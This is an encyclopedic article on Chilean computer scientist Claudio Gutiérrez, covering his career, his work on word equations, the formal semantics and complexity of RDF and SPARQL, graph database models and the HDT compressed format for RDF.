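# Claudio Gutiérrez, computer scientist at the Universidad de Chile

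## Who is Claudio Gutiérrez and how did his career develop?

Claudio Gutiérrez is a Chilean mathematician and computer scientist. He is a full professor in the computer science department (Departamento de Ciencias de la Computación, DCC) of the Universidad de Chile in Santiago, and a senior researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), a publicly funded Chilean research institute. He is best known for his work on the mathematical theory of RDF and SPARQL, the data format and the query language of the Semantic Web. He has also worked on graph databases and knowledge graphs, and he writes on the history of science, engineering and education in Chile. He is not the Costa Rican philosopher Claudio Gutiérrez Carranza, who wrote on artificial intelligence, or Claudio Gutiérrez-Soto of the Universidad del Bío-Bío.

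The Semantic Web is a project to publish data on the Web in a form whose meaning programs can process, whereas most of the Web consists of pages for people to read. Its standard format, RDF (Resource Description Framework), breaks information into triples, which are statements of the form (subject, predicate, object), such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile) and (Chile, located in, South America). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, as Chile is here, so a set of triples forms a graph in which the things are nodes and the predicates label the links between them. A query language is a formal notation for querying stored data without specifying how the computer should search. In SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF, the simplest query is a triple with a gap in it. The pattern (?x, capital of, Chile) matches every triple that has those last two parts, and the value of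 ?x, here Santiago, is the answer.

### Education and word equations

Gutiérrez came to computer science through mathematics and logic. He received a licenciatura, the Chilean first degree, in mathematics from the Universidad de Chile in 1981, and a second degree, in exact sciences, from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in 1993. The level of the second degree is unclear because his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2014 lists it as a magíster (a master's degree), while his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2023 lists it as another licenciatura, with mathematical logic as the specialty. He received his Ph.D. in computer science from Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 1999. Neither CV gives the title of his thesis or the name of an adviser, but his papers from 1998 are about word equations, apart from one on allegories, an algebraic abstraction of the calculus of binary relations.

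A word equation is an equation between strings of letters and unknowns. Solving it means replacing each unknown with a string so that the two sides become identical. For the equation xa = ax, where x is the unknown and the available letters are a and b, the empty string is a solution. If x is not empty, it must begin with a, because the right-hand side does. Substituting x = ax′ and cancelling the first a on both sides gives x′a = ax′, the same equation for a shorter unknown. Repeating this step shows that x contains only a's, so the solutions are the empty string, a, aa, aaa and so on. The equation xa = bx has no solution, because the left side always contains one more a than the right.

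Tricks like these stop working once several unknowns each occur many times. A computer can try all strings in order of length, but if there is no solution it will search forever. In 1977 the Soviet mathematician G. S. Makanin proved that there is a procedure that always stops with the right answer. In 1983 he extended the result to free groups, where every letter a has an inverse a⁻¹ and the two cancel when adjacent.

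Diekert, Gutiérrez and Hagenah report in *The existential theory of equations with rational constraints in free groups is PSPACE-complete* (2001) that the first complexity estimates for Makanin's algorithm were towers of exponentials, and that it took more than twenty years to lower the bound to exponential space, meaning an amount of memory exponential in the length of the equation. Gutiérrez gave that bound in a paper at the 1998 Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), the year before his doctorate.

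Equations in free groups looked much harder. Antoni Kościelski and Leszek Pacholski had shown that Makanin's algorithm for them is not primitive recursive, meaning that the resources it needs grow faster than any function computable by a program that must fix the number of rounds of every loop before entering it. In 1999, Wojciech Plandowski used data compression to cut the memory needed for ordinary word equations from exponential to polynomial, which puts that problem in the class PSPACE. Gutiérrez extended this method to free groups and presented the result at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in 2000. It is probably the most striking of his early results, given how inefficient the previous algorithm was.

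The 2001 paper gives a clean method for turning group equations into string equations. Cancellation makes group equations difficult, so the method removes it before solving anything. It first introduces new unknowns to break every long equation into pieces with three factors each. It then applies a short lemma about strings u, v and w in which nothing cancels internally. Their product uvw equals 1 in the group exactly when there are strings P, Q and R with u = PQ, v = Q⁻¹R and w = R⁻¹P⁻¹. For example, with P = a, Q = b and R = c, the three factors are ab, b⁻¹c and c⁻¹a⁻¹, and each part of their product cancels with its inverse. The group equation uvw = 1 can therefore be replaced with three string equations in the unknowns P, Q and R. Inverses remain only as an operation (an "involution") that reverses a string and swaps each letter for its partner, and the translated formula is only linearly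 longer than the original.

Volker Diekert and Christian Hagenah, at the Universität Stuttgart, had been working independently in the same direction and drew on some of Gutiérrez's ideas. Their joint paper with him adds what they call rational constraints, which allow each unknown to be restricted to a set that a finite automaton can describe, such as the powers of ab. Plandowski's theorem did not cover this setting, so the three had to rework his whole construction, and they describe the paper as "(involuntarily) self-contained". They prove that the problem with constraints is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved that way.

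Nearly all the work in proving that theorem goes into the upper bound. For the lower bound, Diekert and colleagues cite an older result of Dexter Kozen, that deciding whether several automata accept a common string is PSPACE-hard. Kozen's problem can be posed in the new setting by attaching all the automata as constraints to one unknown, with no equation involved. The hardness therefore comes from the constraints, so the same argument gives no lower bound for equations without them, and the theorem does not determine how hard such equations are.

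### The DCC and the research centres

Gutiérrez has been at the Universidad de Chile since 2000, according to *Claudio Gutierrez*, his profile at ANID, the national research agency. He became associate professor in 2004 and still held that rank in his CV of about 2014, so his promotion to profesor titular (full professor) must have come later. The ANID profile lists him as profesor titular but doesn't date the promotion, because it has a single entry running from 2000.

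His subject changed within a few years of his arrival. The computer science bibliography dblp lists, under *Claudio Gutierrez 0001*, a 2002 paper on building yearbooks with RDF, written with his student Ernesto Krsulovic, and a 2003 workshop paper on querying RDF databases, written with Carlos Hurtado and Alberto Mendelzon. His last work on word equations was the journal version of the free-group paper, published in 2005. Some of his method carried over to RDF. In both areas he starts from a formal definition and asks which questions about it a computer can decide and how much computation that takes.

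The move coincided with a series of research centres, all funded by the Millennium Science Initiative, a Chilean state programme. The first was the Center for Web Research, under Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a DCC professor and specialist in Web search. It covered search, data mining and what it called the logical and semantic aspects of the Web. Gutiérrez gives his membership as 2003 to 2007, but *Especial 50 años DCC* (2025), in the department's magazine Revista Bits de Ciencia, gives the centre's dates as only 2002 to 2004. If his dates are right, the centre must have run longer than that.

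The Center for Semantic Web Research came next. Its dates also differ slightly between sources, with 2014 to 2017 in Gutiérrez's CV and 2013 to 2016 in the magazine's description. The center brought together thirteen researchers from the Universidad de Chile and the Universidad Católica to connect the Semantic Web and database theory, two fields that had developed separately. Gutiérrez had been working across both for a decade.

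The IMFD, which opened in 2018, has a wider scope. In *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos*, an account of its first year, its communications director Noemí Miranda compares its approach to data with the way biology studies the cell or physics the atom, both as a basic unit and as part of larger systems. The Universidad de Chile and the Universidad Católica are again the hosts, and researchers from four other universities take part. Computer scientists work alongside political scientists, statisticians and communication scholars. The institute's five opening projects included work on a standard query language for graph databases, explainable artificial intelligence, maps of social data for conflict-ridden districts of Santiago and the Araucanía, and defences against disinformation.

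Miranda credits no individual founder but names Pablo Barceló, then of the DCC, as deputy director. The membership shows the institute's origins in the Semantic Web centre, since all six DCC professors whom the magazine places there (Barceló, Gutiérrez, Jorge Pérez, Aidan Hogan, Bárbara Poblete and Benjamín Bustos) were in the IMFD from its first year. Gutiérrez was one of three senior researchers, with Baeza-Yates and Leopoldo Bertossi, alongside fifteen associate researchers. Miranda does not say what duties go with the title, but all three had long careers behind them, so it may reflect standing more than a particular job.

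### Electronic documents and public data

In 2003 and 2004, Gutiérrez also sat on the committee that designed Chile's XML standard for electronic documents. Government agencies needed the standard so that their software could read each other's documents. XML is a text format that tags each part of a document, so that a program can tell, say, the date from the signature.

The outcome was very likely Decree 81, which the government issued in 2004. Revista Bits de Ciencia calls it the first technical standard for digitising state documents and procedures, and credits unnamed DCC professors with the technical advice. The decree sets minimum requirements for how agencies create, send, receive, process and store electronic documents, both among themselves and with citizens and companies. Gutiérrez led a project on XML and electronic government at a Chilean-Korean centre from 2004 to 2006. In 2005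 he and six co-authors published a paper on Chile's adoption of XML.

He returned to public data in 2010, when he and Krsulovic designed and built Data.gob, a portal through which the state publishes open data. Gutiérrez also lists a 2014 project on open scientific data for the research agency of the time, and work in 2022 on the digital platform of the Constitutional Convention, the elected body that drafted a new constitution for Chile.

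### Students and co-authors

Five people have written doctoral theses under him, and between them they cover most of his interests in computing:

| Student | Year | Subject of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo Angles | 2009 | Graph database models and RDF |
| Mauro San Martín | 2012 | A data model for social networks |
| Javier Fernández | 2014 | A compact binary form of RDF |
| Daniel Hernández | 2020 | Incomplete data in SPARQL |
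| Camilo Garrido | 2021 | Dictionaries as networks of words |

Angles, who went on to the Universidad de Talca, has remained a regular co-author, first on graph databases and then on what SPARQL can express. Miguel Martínez-Prieto and Pablo de la Fuente also supervised Fernández. Applications of that line of work include publishing Spanish census data. Hernández had already written an engineering thesis and a master's thesis with Gutiérrez. Unlike the others, Garrido's topic belongs as much to linguistics as to databases. A dictionary defines words using other words, so one can draw it as a graph and ask which words keep it connected.

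Gutiérrez's master's students include Jonathan Hayes, whose 2004 diploma thesis for the Technische Universität Darmstadt proposed a graph model for RDF. Gutiérrez had barely started his own work on RDF at the time, and Angles finished five years later.

Gutiérrez did his early work on RDF as a database model with Hurtado and Mendelzon. He worked with Hurtado and Alejandro Vaisman on adding time to RDF and on updating it, and with Sergio Muñoz on simplifying RDFS, the vocabulary of classes and properties that lets a program infer new triples from given ones. He worked on SPARQL with Pérez, who was at the DCC, and Marcelo Arenas, of the Universidad Católica. He, Valeria Fionda and Giuseppe Pirrò studied how a program can navigate data across many websites. He has written about the history and querying of knowledge graphs with Juan Sequeda, and about the history of computing in Chile with his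 DCC colleague Juan Álvarez. Outside these areas, he has published with María Cecilia Rivara on the computation required by repeated bisection, a geometric method, and with Jorge Soto-Andrade and Juan Carlos Letelier on computability in theoretical biology.

### Honours

Soon after moving to Semantic Web research, Gutiérrez won three best-paper awards in three years. He later won two more prizes for work that had held up over a decade.

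- 2005: best paper at the European Semantic Web Conference (ESWC), for "Temporal RDF", with Hurtado and Vaisman.
- 2006: best paper at the International Semantic Web Conference (ISWC), for "Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL", with Pérez and Arenas.
- 2007: best paper at ESWC, for "Minimal Deductive Systems for RDF", with Muñoz and Pérez.
- 2014: Alberto O. Mendelzon Test-of-Time Award of the Symposium on Principles of Database Systems (PODS), for "Foundations of Semantic Web Databases" (2004), with Hurtado and Mendelzon.
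- 2016: Ten-Year Award of the Semantic Web Science Association, for the SPARQL paper of 2006.

The PODS award goes to the papers from ten years earlier that have had the most impact. ACM SIGMOD's *Conference Program* (2014) lists two winners that year, one by Gutiérrez, Hurtado and Mendelzon and the other by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, on translating data between formats. In its citation, the ACM PODS committee called the paper by Gutiérrez, Hurtado and Mendelzon the symposium's first on Semantic Web databases and "instrumental in bringing traditional database techniques into semantic Web". The prize is named after Mendelzon, a professor at the University of Toronto who died in 2005, and the committee meant the award partly to recognize him posthumously.

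ANID's profile of his co-author, *Marcelo Arenas*, also lists both the Ten-Year Award and the 2006 prize for the same paper. Revista Bits de Ciencia's selection of awards to DCC staff, which runs to 2024, lists no later honour for Gutiérrez.

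## What did he establish about RDF and SPARQL?

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the Web's technical standards, issued RDF in the late 1990s and published a first draft of SPARQL in 2004. The draft had no mathematical definition of what a query means. The working group relied mostly on example queries with their expected output, and people argued at length on the mailing lists about cases the examples did not settle. In *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL*, Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez (2006) found ambiguities and gaps in that year's version. Each operator was easy to understand alone, but combining them caused problems. Without a mathematical definition, nobody could work out how much computation a query might take or prove that two queries always give the same answers. Without such a proof, a database cannot safely replace a slow query with a faster one.

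### Blank nodes and redundancy

Gutiérrez started with the data. In "Foundations of Semantic Web Databases" (2004), he, Hurtado and Mendelzon studied when one RDF graph follows from another and when a graph contains redundant triples. The journal version is *Foundations of Semantic Web databases* (2011). The difficulty comes from blank nodes, which stand for something that exists without naming it. Here is a graph of two triples in which X is blank:

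- (Ana, knows, Luis)
- (Ana, knows, X)

The second triple means that Ana knows someone. The first already implies this, so deleting the second loses no information. But if the graph also contains (X, lives in, Arica), then Ana knows someone who lives in Arica. This does not follow from her knowing Luis, so no triple is redundant.

A homomorphism is a function that may replace blank nodes with other nodes, leaves names unchanged, and turns every triple of one graph into a triple of another. A graph is lean if no homomorphism turns it into a proper part of itself. The two-triple graph is not lean, because replacing X with Luis leaves only the first triple. The three-triple graph is lean, because the same replacement would require the triple (Luis, lives in, Arica), which is missing.

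Homomorphisms can also be used to test entailment, which means that a graph H must be true whenever a graph G is. If neither graph uses the RDFS vocabulary, G entails H exactly when there is a homomorphism from H to G. If H has no blank nodes, a program only has to check that each triple in H is also in G. Otherwise it has to search for suitable replacements for the blank nodes, and the problem becomes NP-complete, one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

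Entailment is hard to test in general because map colouring can be expressed as an entailment problem. Suppose G consists of three nodes named red, green and blue, with a "differs from" triple from each to the other two. Suppose H has one blank node per country and a "differs from" triple for each pair of neighbours. A homomorphism from H to G then gives each country one of the three colours so that no neighbours match. A fast general test for entailment would therefore also decide which maps can be coloured this way, which is an NP-complete problem.

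Redundancy matters for querying because two graphs with the same meaning should give the same answers. A search for the people Ana knows returns Luis and X on the two-triple graph, but only Luis on its lean version. Pérez, Arenas and Gutiérrez assumed lean data in 2006 for this reason, and noted that the W3C draft did not discuss the issue. Arenas, Gutiérrez and Pérez explain in *Foundations of RDF Databases* that the final standard gives blank nodes in the data no special meaning. This part of the theory has therefore had less effect on SPARQL than the work on queries.

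### What a query means

The 2006 paper and its longer journal version, *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL* (Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez, 2009), define the answer to a query as a set of mappings. A mapping gives values to some or all of the query's variables. Two mappings are compatible, and can be merged, if they agree on every variable they share, so mappings with no variable in common are always compatible.

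Consider three people, with one triple for each filled cell, such as (p1, name, Ana):

| Person | name | email | page |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Ana | ana@mail | |
| p2 | Luis | | luis-page |
| p3 | Rosa | rosa@mail | rosa-page |

A single triple pattern such as (?p, name, ?n) produces one mapping per matching triple, here three. Four operators build larger patterns from smaller ones:

- P1 AND P2 merges every compatible pair of mappings, one from each side.
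- P1 UNION P2 collects the mappings from both sides.
- P1 OPT P2 gives the same merged mappings as AND, and also keeps each mapping from P1 that is compatible with nothing in P2.
- P FILTER R keeps the mappings that satisfy a condition R, such as ?n = Ana, or bound(?e), which is true if ?e has a value.

In the query (?p, name, ?n) OPT (?p, email, ?e), the left side yields three mappings, for p1, p2 and p3, and the right side yields two, for p1 and p3. The mappings for Ana and Rosa merge with the ones that contain their email addresses. The mapping for Luis has no match on the right, so it stays in the answer with no value for ?e. If the query used AND instead of OPT, the answer would leave Luis out. No source on the Semantic Web can be expected to contain everything about a person, so a query language without OPT would lose many partial answers.

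The position of the brackets also matters. In shorthand, the pattern ((name OPT email) OPT page) returns Luis with his web page, but (name OPT (email OPT page)) returns him without it, because the page is now an optional addition to an email address that he does not have. The definition evaluates both patterns from the inside out. The meaning of a pattern depends only on the meanings of its parts, a property that logicians call compositionality.

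### The cost of an answer

The three authors measured difficulty by how hard it is to decide, given the data, a pattern and a mapping, whether the mapping is one of the answers. That difficulty depends on which operators the pattern may use.

| Operators | Cost of checking one mapping |
|---|---|
| AND, FILTER | At most proportional to pattern size times data size |
| AND, FILTER, UNION | NP-complete |
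| AND, FILTER, OPT | PSPACE-complete |
| AND, UNION, OPT | PSPACE-complete |
| All four | PSPACE-complete |

UNION makes the problem harder because it introduces choices. The proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not y". Each clause becomes a UNION of its alternatives, AND joins the clauses, and a FILTER excludes any selection that contains both x and not x. Checking the mapping then means finding one alternative from each clause without contradiction, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

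OPT makes evaluation harder still. To confirm that Luis belongs in the answer without an email address, a program must check that no mapping from the optional part fits. If the optional part contains another OPT, each of those checks requires another of the same kind. Nested OPTs can therefore encode statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", and deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. Arenas and colleagues report that Schmidt and colleagues later strengthened both results by showing that AND and UNION suffice for NP-completeness and that OPT alone suffices for PSPACE-completeness.

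These worst cases come from the size of the query. For any fixed pattern, the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. People usually write short queries over large datasets, so this growth rate is probably more relevant to everyday use.

Schmidt also found a mistake in the 2006 paper, which claimed that P1 OPT (P2 UNION P3) always equals (P1 OPT P2) UNION (P1 OPT P3). The rule fails if, for example, P1 retrieves names, P2 emails and P3 pages, and Ana has an email address but no page. The first pattern returns her once, with her email address. The second also returns her without it, because the right-hand OPT keeps her name even when it finds no page. The paper used the rule to prove that every pattern is equivalent to a UNION of UNION-free patterns. That theorem is still true, and the 2009 version proves it with a corrected rule.

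### Well-designed patterns

Some uses of OPT give odd results. Here is one on the same data:

(?x, name, Luis) OPT ((?y, name, Ana) OPT (?x, email, ?e))

Evaluated from the inside out, the bracketed part pairs Ana with each person who has an email address, so ?x is p1 or p3. Luis is p2, so neither matches him, and the answer is Luis alone, with no value for ?y. Without the email clause, Ana appears in the answer. An optional clause should only add information, but this one removes some.

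ARQ, Hewlett-Packard's SPARQL software, worked differently at the time, going through a pattern depth-first and carrying partial results along. On this query the method starts with Luis, adds Ana, fails to find an email address for Luis, and returns Luis and Ana. It is efficient, but Pérez and colleagues showed that it can make the result of P1 AND P2 depend on which part comes first.

They traced the disagreements to one kind of pattern. In the example, ?x occurs in the inner optional part and again outside the brackets, but not in (?y, name, Ana), the part the email clause is supposed to extend. A pattern without UNION is well designed if this never happens, that is, if for every subpattern (P1 OPT P2), any variable that occurs both in P2 and outside the subpattern also occurs in P1. The 2009 definition also requires that a FILTER mention only variables from the pattern it filters. A program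 can test the condition in time proportional to the square of the pattern's length, and every query in the W3C document of 2006 satisfied it. The inside-out and depth-first methods always agree on well-designed patterns, so software can use the faster one without changing the meaning of the query.

Evaluation also becomes easier, dropping from PSPACE-complete to coNP-complete, because the answers to a well-designed pattern are exactly its maximal partial solutions. A partial solution matches the compulsory part of the pattern and perhaps some of the optional parts, and it is maximal if no other partial solution extends it. To show that a partial solution is not an answer, one only needs to give another that extends it, which a program can check quickly. Problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs form the class coNP. Nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest of them,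 but they don't involve the long alternation of "for every" and "there is" found in PSPACE-complete problems.

Well-designed patterns also allow rewriting, for example from ((P1 OPT P2) AND P3) to ((P1 AND P3) OPT P2). AND and FILTER can shrink the intermediate results and OPT never does, so it is usually more efficient to leave the OPTs until last. This matters because OPT is common. *Static Analysis and Optimization of Semantic Web Queries* cites a log from DBpedia, a public dataset drawn from Wikipedia, in which more than 45% of the distinct queries analysed contain it.

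### The effect on the W3C standard

In a November 2006 blog post, *SPARQL, like Gaul, is dividied into three parts*, Andy Seaborne, one of the editors of SPARQL, wrote that the working group was considering an algebra based on "Semantics of SPARQL", a follow-up report by Pérez, Arenas and Gutiérrez. Implementers in the group wanted it because it would let them use existing knowledge about optimising relational databases, which store data in tables. The change would alter the results of nested optionals like the Luis query, but Seaborne had seen such queries only in artificial tests.

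The group's proposal differed from the report on one point. Suppose a FILTER inside an optional part tests a variable that gets its value outside that part. If the query is evaluated strictly from the inside out, the variable has no value yet, so the test fails and the optional part never matches. Seaborne said that people do write such queries. The proposal therefore applied the condition after joining the two sides, as an outer join does in SQL, the standard language for relational databases.

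The SPARQL specification was not yet final when Seaborne wrote his post. It became a W3C Recommendation on 15 January 2008, according to Cover Pages, an online reference on markup languages. In their journal article, Pérez and colleagues state that the official specification "formalizes a semantics based on our work". This is their own account, but Seaborne's post supports it on a specific point. They say that the standard still departs from inside-out evaluation only when a FILTER is directly inside an OPT, which is the exception he had described. Angles and Gutiérrez proved in 2008 that this exception does not change which queries the language can express.

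The 2009 article and the standard also differ on variables without a value. In the article, the condition "?e is not ana@mail" is true for Luis, who has no ?e, so he passes the filter. The standard treats the comparison as an error and drops him. According to the article, none of its complexity results depends on this difference.

### Time, inference and expressive power

In "Temporal RDF" (2005), Gutiérrez, Hurtado and Vaisman extend the theory by attaching times to triples, so that (Ana, works at, DCC) can hold in 2003 and not in 2004. Blank nodes need care because "the same person worked here in both years" is a stronger statement than "someone worked here in each year". "Temporal RDF" defines entailment for these graphs and proves that adding time does not raise its asymptotic complexity.

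In work with Muñoz and Pérez in 2007 and 2009, Gutiérrez reduced the RDFS vocabulary to the five terms that most inferences depend on. These terms express that one class is part of another, that one property is a special case of another, that a thing belongs to a class, and which classes a property's subjects and objects belong to. For example, a program can infer (Santiago, type, City) from (Santiago, type, Capital) and (Capital, subclass of, City). The three researchers also gave a set of rules for this fragment that derives every valid consequence and nothing else.

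The W3C's rules had missed some consequences. Suppose that "paints" is a special case of an unnamed property X (a blank node), and that every subject of X is an artist. If Ana paints a mural, it follows that she is an artist. The obvious derivation uses the triple (Ana, X, mural), but RDF does not allow a blank node as a predicate, so the W3C rules could not reach the conclusion. Draltan Marin had pointed out the problem in a technical report at the Universidad de Chile, and the new system adds two rules that reach the conclusion without that triple.

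The fragment also permits fast inference. A chain of n subclass statements has roughly n²/2 consequences, so writing them all out is wasteful when checking only one. The 2007 paper shows how to decide in O(n log n) time whether a graph of size n entails a given triple that has no blank nodes.

In 2008, Gutiérrez and Angles proved that SPARQL has exactly the same expressive power as relational algebra, the set of table operations behind SQL. Their proof uses a version of Datalog, a language of logical rules, that has negation but no recursion. Arenas and colleagues give the translation, in which one rule produces the merged mappings of an OPT and another produces the unmatched ones, filling their gaps with a special value, null. Null must count as compatible with anything, but ordinary Datalog treats it like any other value, so the translation needs extra rules that cover each combination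 of null and non-null.

Unlike relational algebra, the 2006 version of SPARQL had no operator for subtracting one table from another, but it could do so indirectly. For example, adding FILTER ¬bound(?e) to the first email query above leaves only Luis, the one person without an email address.

The theorem means that SPARQL, as it stood in 2008, had the same expressive power as relational algebra, which was already well understood. SPARQL therefore could not follow a chain of links of unknown length, as one might want to do in a graph, because relational algebra cannot. Despite this equivalence, not all database techniques carry over to SPARQL. The classical results on reordering outer joins, for example, depend on comparisons with null failing, whereas in SPARQL a missing value is compatible with everything.

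### Duplicates

In all the results so far, an answer is a set, in which each mapping occurs once. Real query systems usually keep duplicates, because removing them takes extra computation and sums and averages can be wrong without them. If we apply the pattern (name AND (email UNION page)) to the table of people and keep only the names, the answer as a set is Ana, Luis and Rosa. With duplicates, Rosa appears twice, once for her email address and once for her page, so a count gives four contacts instead of three.

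In 2006, Gutiérrez and his coauthors left out duplicates to isolate the core of the language. They covered duplicates in a technical report the same year, which they describe as the starting point for the W3C's treatment. In the 2009 article they used sets again, arguing that set-based theory had served SQL well even though SQL keeps duplicates. They left open whether the article's complexity results carry over to queries that keep duplicates.

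A multiset is a collection that records how many copies it has of each element. In *The multiset semantics of SPARQL patterns*, Angles and Gutierrez (2016) set out how each SPARQL operator changes the number of copies. AND multiplies the numbers for each pair it merges, UNION adds them, FILTER leaves them unchanged, and keeping only some variables adds up the copies of mappings that become identical. If one multiset has three copies of *a* and two of *b*, and another has one copy of *a*, SPARQL's form of negation removes every copy of *a* from the first and leaves the two copies of *b*. Subtracting copy by copy would instead leave two of each.

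With that choice, the match with relational algebra and Datalog also holds for duplicates. The SPARQL fragment with AND, UNION, OPT, FILTER, MINUS (an explicit form of negation) and SELECT corresponds exactly to a multiset relational algebra whose five operations are projection, selection, natural join, additive union and the subtraction that removes all copies. It also corresponds to non-recursive Datalog with negation, where the number of copies of a fact is the number of ways to derive it. A developer can use the correspondence to translate a SPARQL query into SQL without changing how often each answer appears.

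*Multiset semantics in SPARQL, Relational Algebra and Datalog* (Angles, Gutierrez and Hernández, 2026) extends the conference paper, partly with material from Hernández's doctoral thesis, and proves the three-way equivalence in more detail. It also compares SPARQL's operators with SQL's wider range. For instance, SQL can subtract multisets copy by copy, but SPARQL has no operator for this.

The multiset papers address the meaning and expressive power of queries with duplicates, but they do not extend the 2009 complexity results to them. The 2016 paper also excludes blank nodes, on the assumption that they do not affect its results. Angles and colleagues say it is still unclear whether there is a best set of multiset operators for SPARQL.

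## What did he contribute to graph databases and knowledge graphs?

RDF is one of several formats that store data as a graph, and Gutiérrez's work on it soon led him to graph databases in general. In 2005, Angles and Gutiérrez argued in *Querying RDF Data from a Graph Database Perspective* that RDF query languages lacked operations that graph database researchers had already developed. One of the most basic is following a chain of links of unknown length.

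### Links of unknown length

Suppose a database stores a family as a table:

| Child | Parent |
|---|---|
| Ana | Eva |
| Eva | Luis |
| Luis | Rosa |

To find Ana's grandparents, a query joins the table to itself once, matching the parent in one row with the child in another, and returns Luis. Each further generation needs another join. No fixed number of joins finds all of Ana's ancestors in every such table, because someone can always add a generation. A graph language can express the search as one pattern, such as parent+, which means one or more consecutive parent links.

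Programmers could see that this query couldn't be written in early SQL, but proving it took significant effort, according to *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (2024). The SQL standard later added recursion. A recursive query starts with Ana's parents, keeps adding the parents of everyone found so far, and stops when a round adds nobody new. SQL can therefore express the query, but the programmer has to write a loop that is built into a graph language.

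SPARQL 1.1 added path patterns like `parent+` in 2013. They only test whether a path exists between two nodes, and a query cannot return the path itself.

### The 2008 survey

A database model is a general scheme for organising data, such as the relational model. Researchers had proposed many graph models since the 1980s, but few had said what a graph model was. Angles and Gutierrez (2008), in *Survey of Graph Database Models*, gave a definition with three parts, following the relational model's inventor, Edgar Codd, who had held that any database model needs data structures, operations and integrity rules:

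- The data, the schema (the description of what the data may contain) or both form a graph or a generalisation of one. In a hypergraph, for example, an edge can join more than two nodes.
- Operations work on the graph directly, by transforming it or by using features such as paths, neighbourhoods and patterns.
- Integrity constraints keep the data consistent. One might require that a parent link always join two people.

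The definition separates graph databases from systems that merely contain links. The survey compares six families of models:

| Model | Basic structure | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pointers and records | Records |
| Relational | Tables | Data and attributes |
| Semantic | Graph | Schema and relations |
| Object-oriented | Objects | Objects and methods |
| Semistructured | Tree | Data and components |
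| Graph | Graph | Data and relations |

Object-oriented databases were the closest in time to graph databases and often used graphs in their definitions. They treat the world as a set of complex objects that change state and send each other messages, whereas graph models treat it as a network of relations. Angles and Gutiérrez were less careful in their comparison with the relational model. They wrote that its query language cannot explore paths, which is true of relational algebra but too strong for SQL, which had supported recursion since 1999.

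The survey appeared after work on graph databases, which had flourished in the first half of the 1990s, had almost stopped. Angles and Gutiérrez give several reasons for the decline: database researchers moved to semistructured data, those working on hypertext moved to XML, others moved to particular applications such as maps, and trees were enough for most purposes. But large networks were becoming common in biology, on the Web and in the study of social groups, and existing query languages offered little help with them.

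Gutiérrez also had a personal link to the earlier period through Mendelzon, his early co-author on RDF, who co-designed the 1989 graph query language GraphLog. Angles and Gutiérrez's 2005 technical report, the first version of the survey, is dedicated to Mendelzon's memory.

The survey describes the models without ranking them, and it leaves out implementations because few existed and there was no standard way to compare them. It is mostly useful as an overview of ideas that later systems could use. By 2017 there were more than a dozen commercial and open-source graph databases.

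### HDT, a compressed format for RDF

RDF files are usually text, with the same long Web addresses repeated thousands of times. Finding a single fact may require a program to read the entire file. HDT is a binary format that tackles both problems. Gutiérrez developed it with Javier Fernández, whose thesis he co-supervised, and Miguel Martínez-Prieto. They introduced it in *Compact Representation of Large RDF Data Sets for Publishing and Exchange* (2010). The following year they and Axel Polleres submitted a specification to the W3C, which published it as a Member Submission, a proposal that is not a standard.

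The name stands for header, dictionary and triples. Here is how the format stores four triples:

- (Santiago, capital of, Chile)
- (Chile, located in, South America)
- (Chile, borders, Peru)
- (Chile, borders, Bolivia)

The header records who published the dataset, how many triples it has, and how the other two parts are encoded. It is written in RDF, so a program can query it before downloading the rest.

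The dictionary stores each name once and gives it a number. Names that occur both as subject and as object come first, so Chile is 1. Numbering then continues separately for the remaining subjects (Santiago is 2) and the remaining objects (Bolivia is 2, Peru 3 and South America 4). The predicates have their own numbers (borders is 1, capital of is 2 and located in is 3). Santiago and Bolivia can share a number because its position in the triple shows whether it refers to a subject or an object.

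Sorted by subject, the triples are now 1 1 2, 1 1 3, 1 3 4 and 2 2 1. HDT drops the subjects, since they simply count upwards, and writes each repeated predicate only once per subject. What remains is two lists of numbers, each with a row of bits in which a 1 marks the end of a group:

| | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | 1 3 2 | 0 1 1 |
| Objects | 2 3 4 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

To find Chile's neighbours, a program looks up "Chile" and "borders" in the dictionary and gets subject 1 and predicate 1. The first group of predicates belongs to subject 1 and contains predicates 1 and 3. Predicate 1 comes first, so its objects are the first group in the second row, 2 and 3, which stand for Bolivia and Peru. A small index, which adds about 5% to the size of the bit rows, lets the program jump straight to the end of any group without unpacking the file.

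*Binary RDF Representation for Publication and Exchange (HDT)*, a 2013 journal article by Fernández, Martínez-Prieto and colleagues, measured the format on five real datasets. The percentages below give the compressed size relative to plain text with one triple per line. "Compressed HDT" further compresses the dictionary and the triples, and ppmdi was the best of the three general-purpose compressors they tried.

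| Dataset | Triples (millions) | Text size (GB) | Plain HDT | gzip | ppmdi | Compressed HDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geonames | 9.4 | 1.00 | 15.45% | 7.67% | 4.80% | 3.16% |
| Wikipedia³ | 47 | 6.88 | 6.62% | 6.97% | 4.10% | 2.22% |
| Dbtune | 58.9 | 9.34 | 12.86% | 9.67% | 4.62% | 1.83% |
| Uniprot | 72.5 | 9.11 | 15.13% | 13.22% | 6.83% | 3.54% |
| DBpedia (English) | 232.5 | 33.12 | 16.77% | 10.36% | 6.64% | 3.89% |

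The article's abstract reports a reduction in size of more than fifteen times. Plain HDT achieves this only on Wikipedia³. It shrinks the other four datasets by a factor of about six to eight, which is less than ordinary gzip does. Compressed HDT is much smaller, 34% to 60% below ppmdi, but it has to be decompressed before it can be queried. The argument for plain HDT is therefore that it is fairly small and can be searched without being decompressed.

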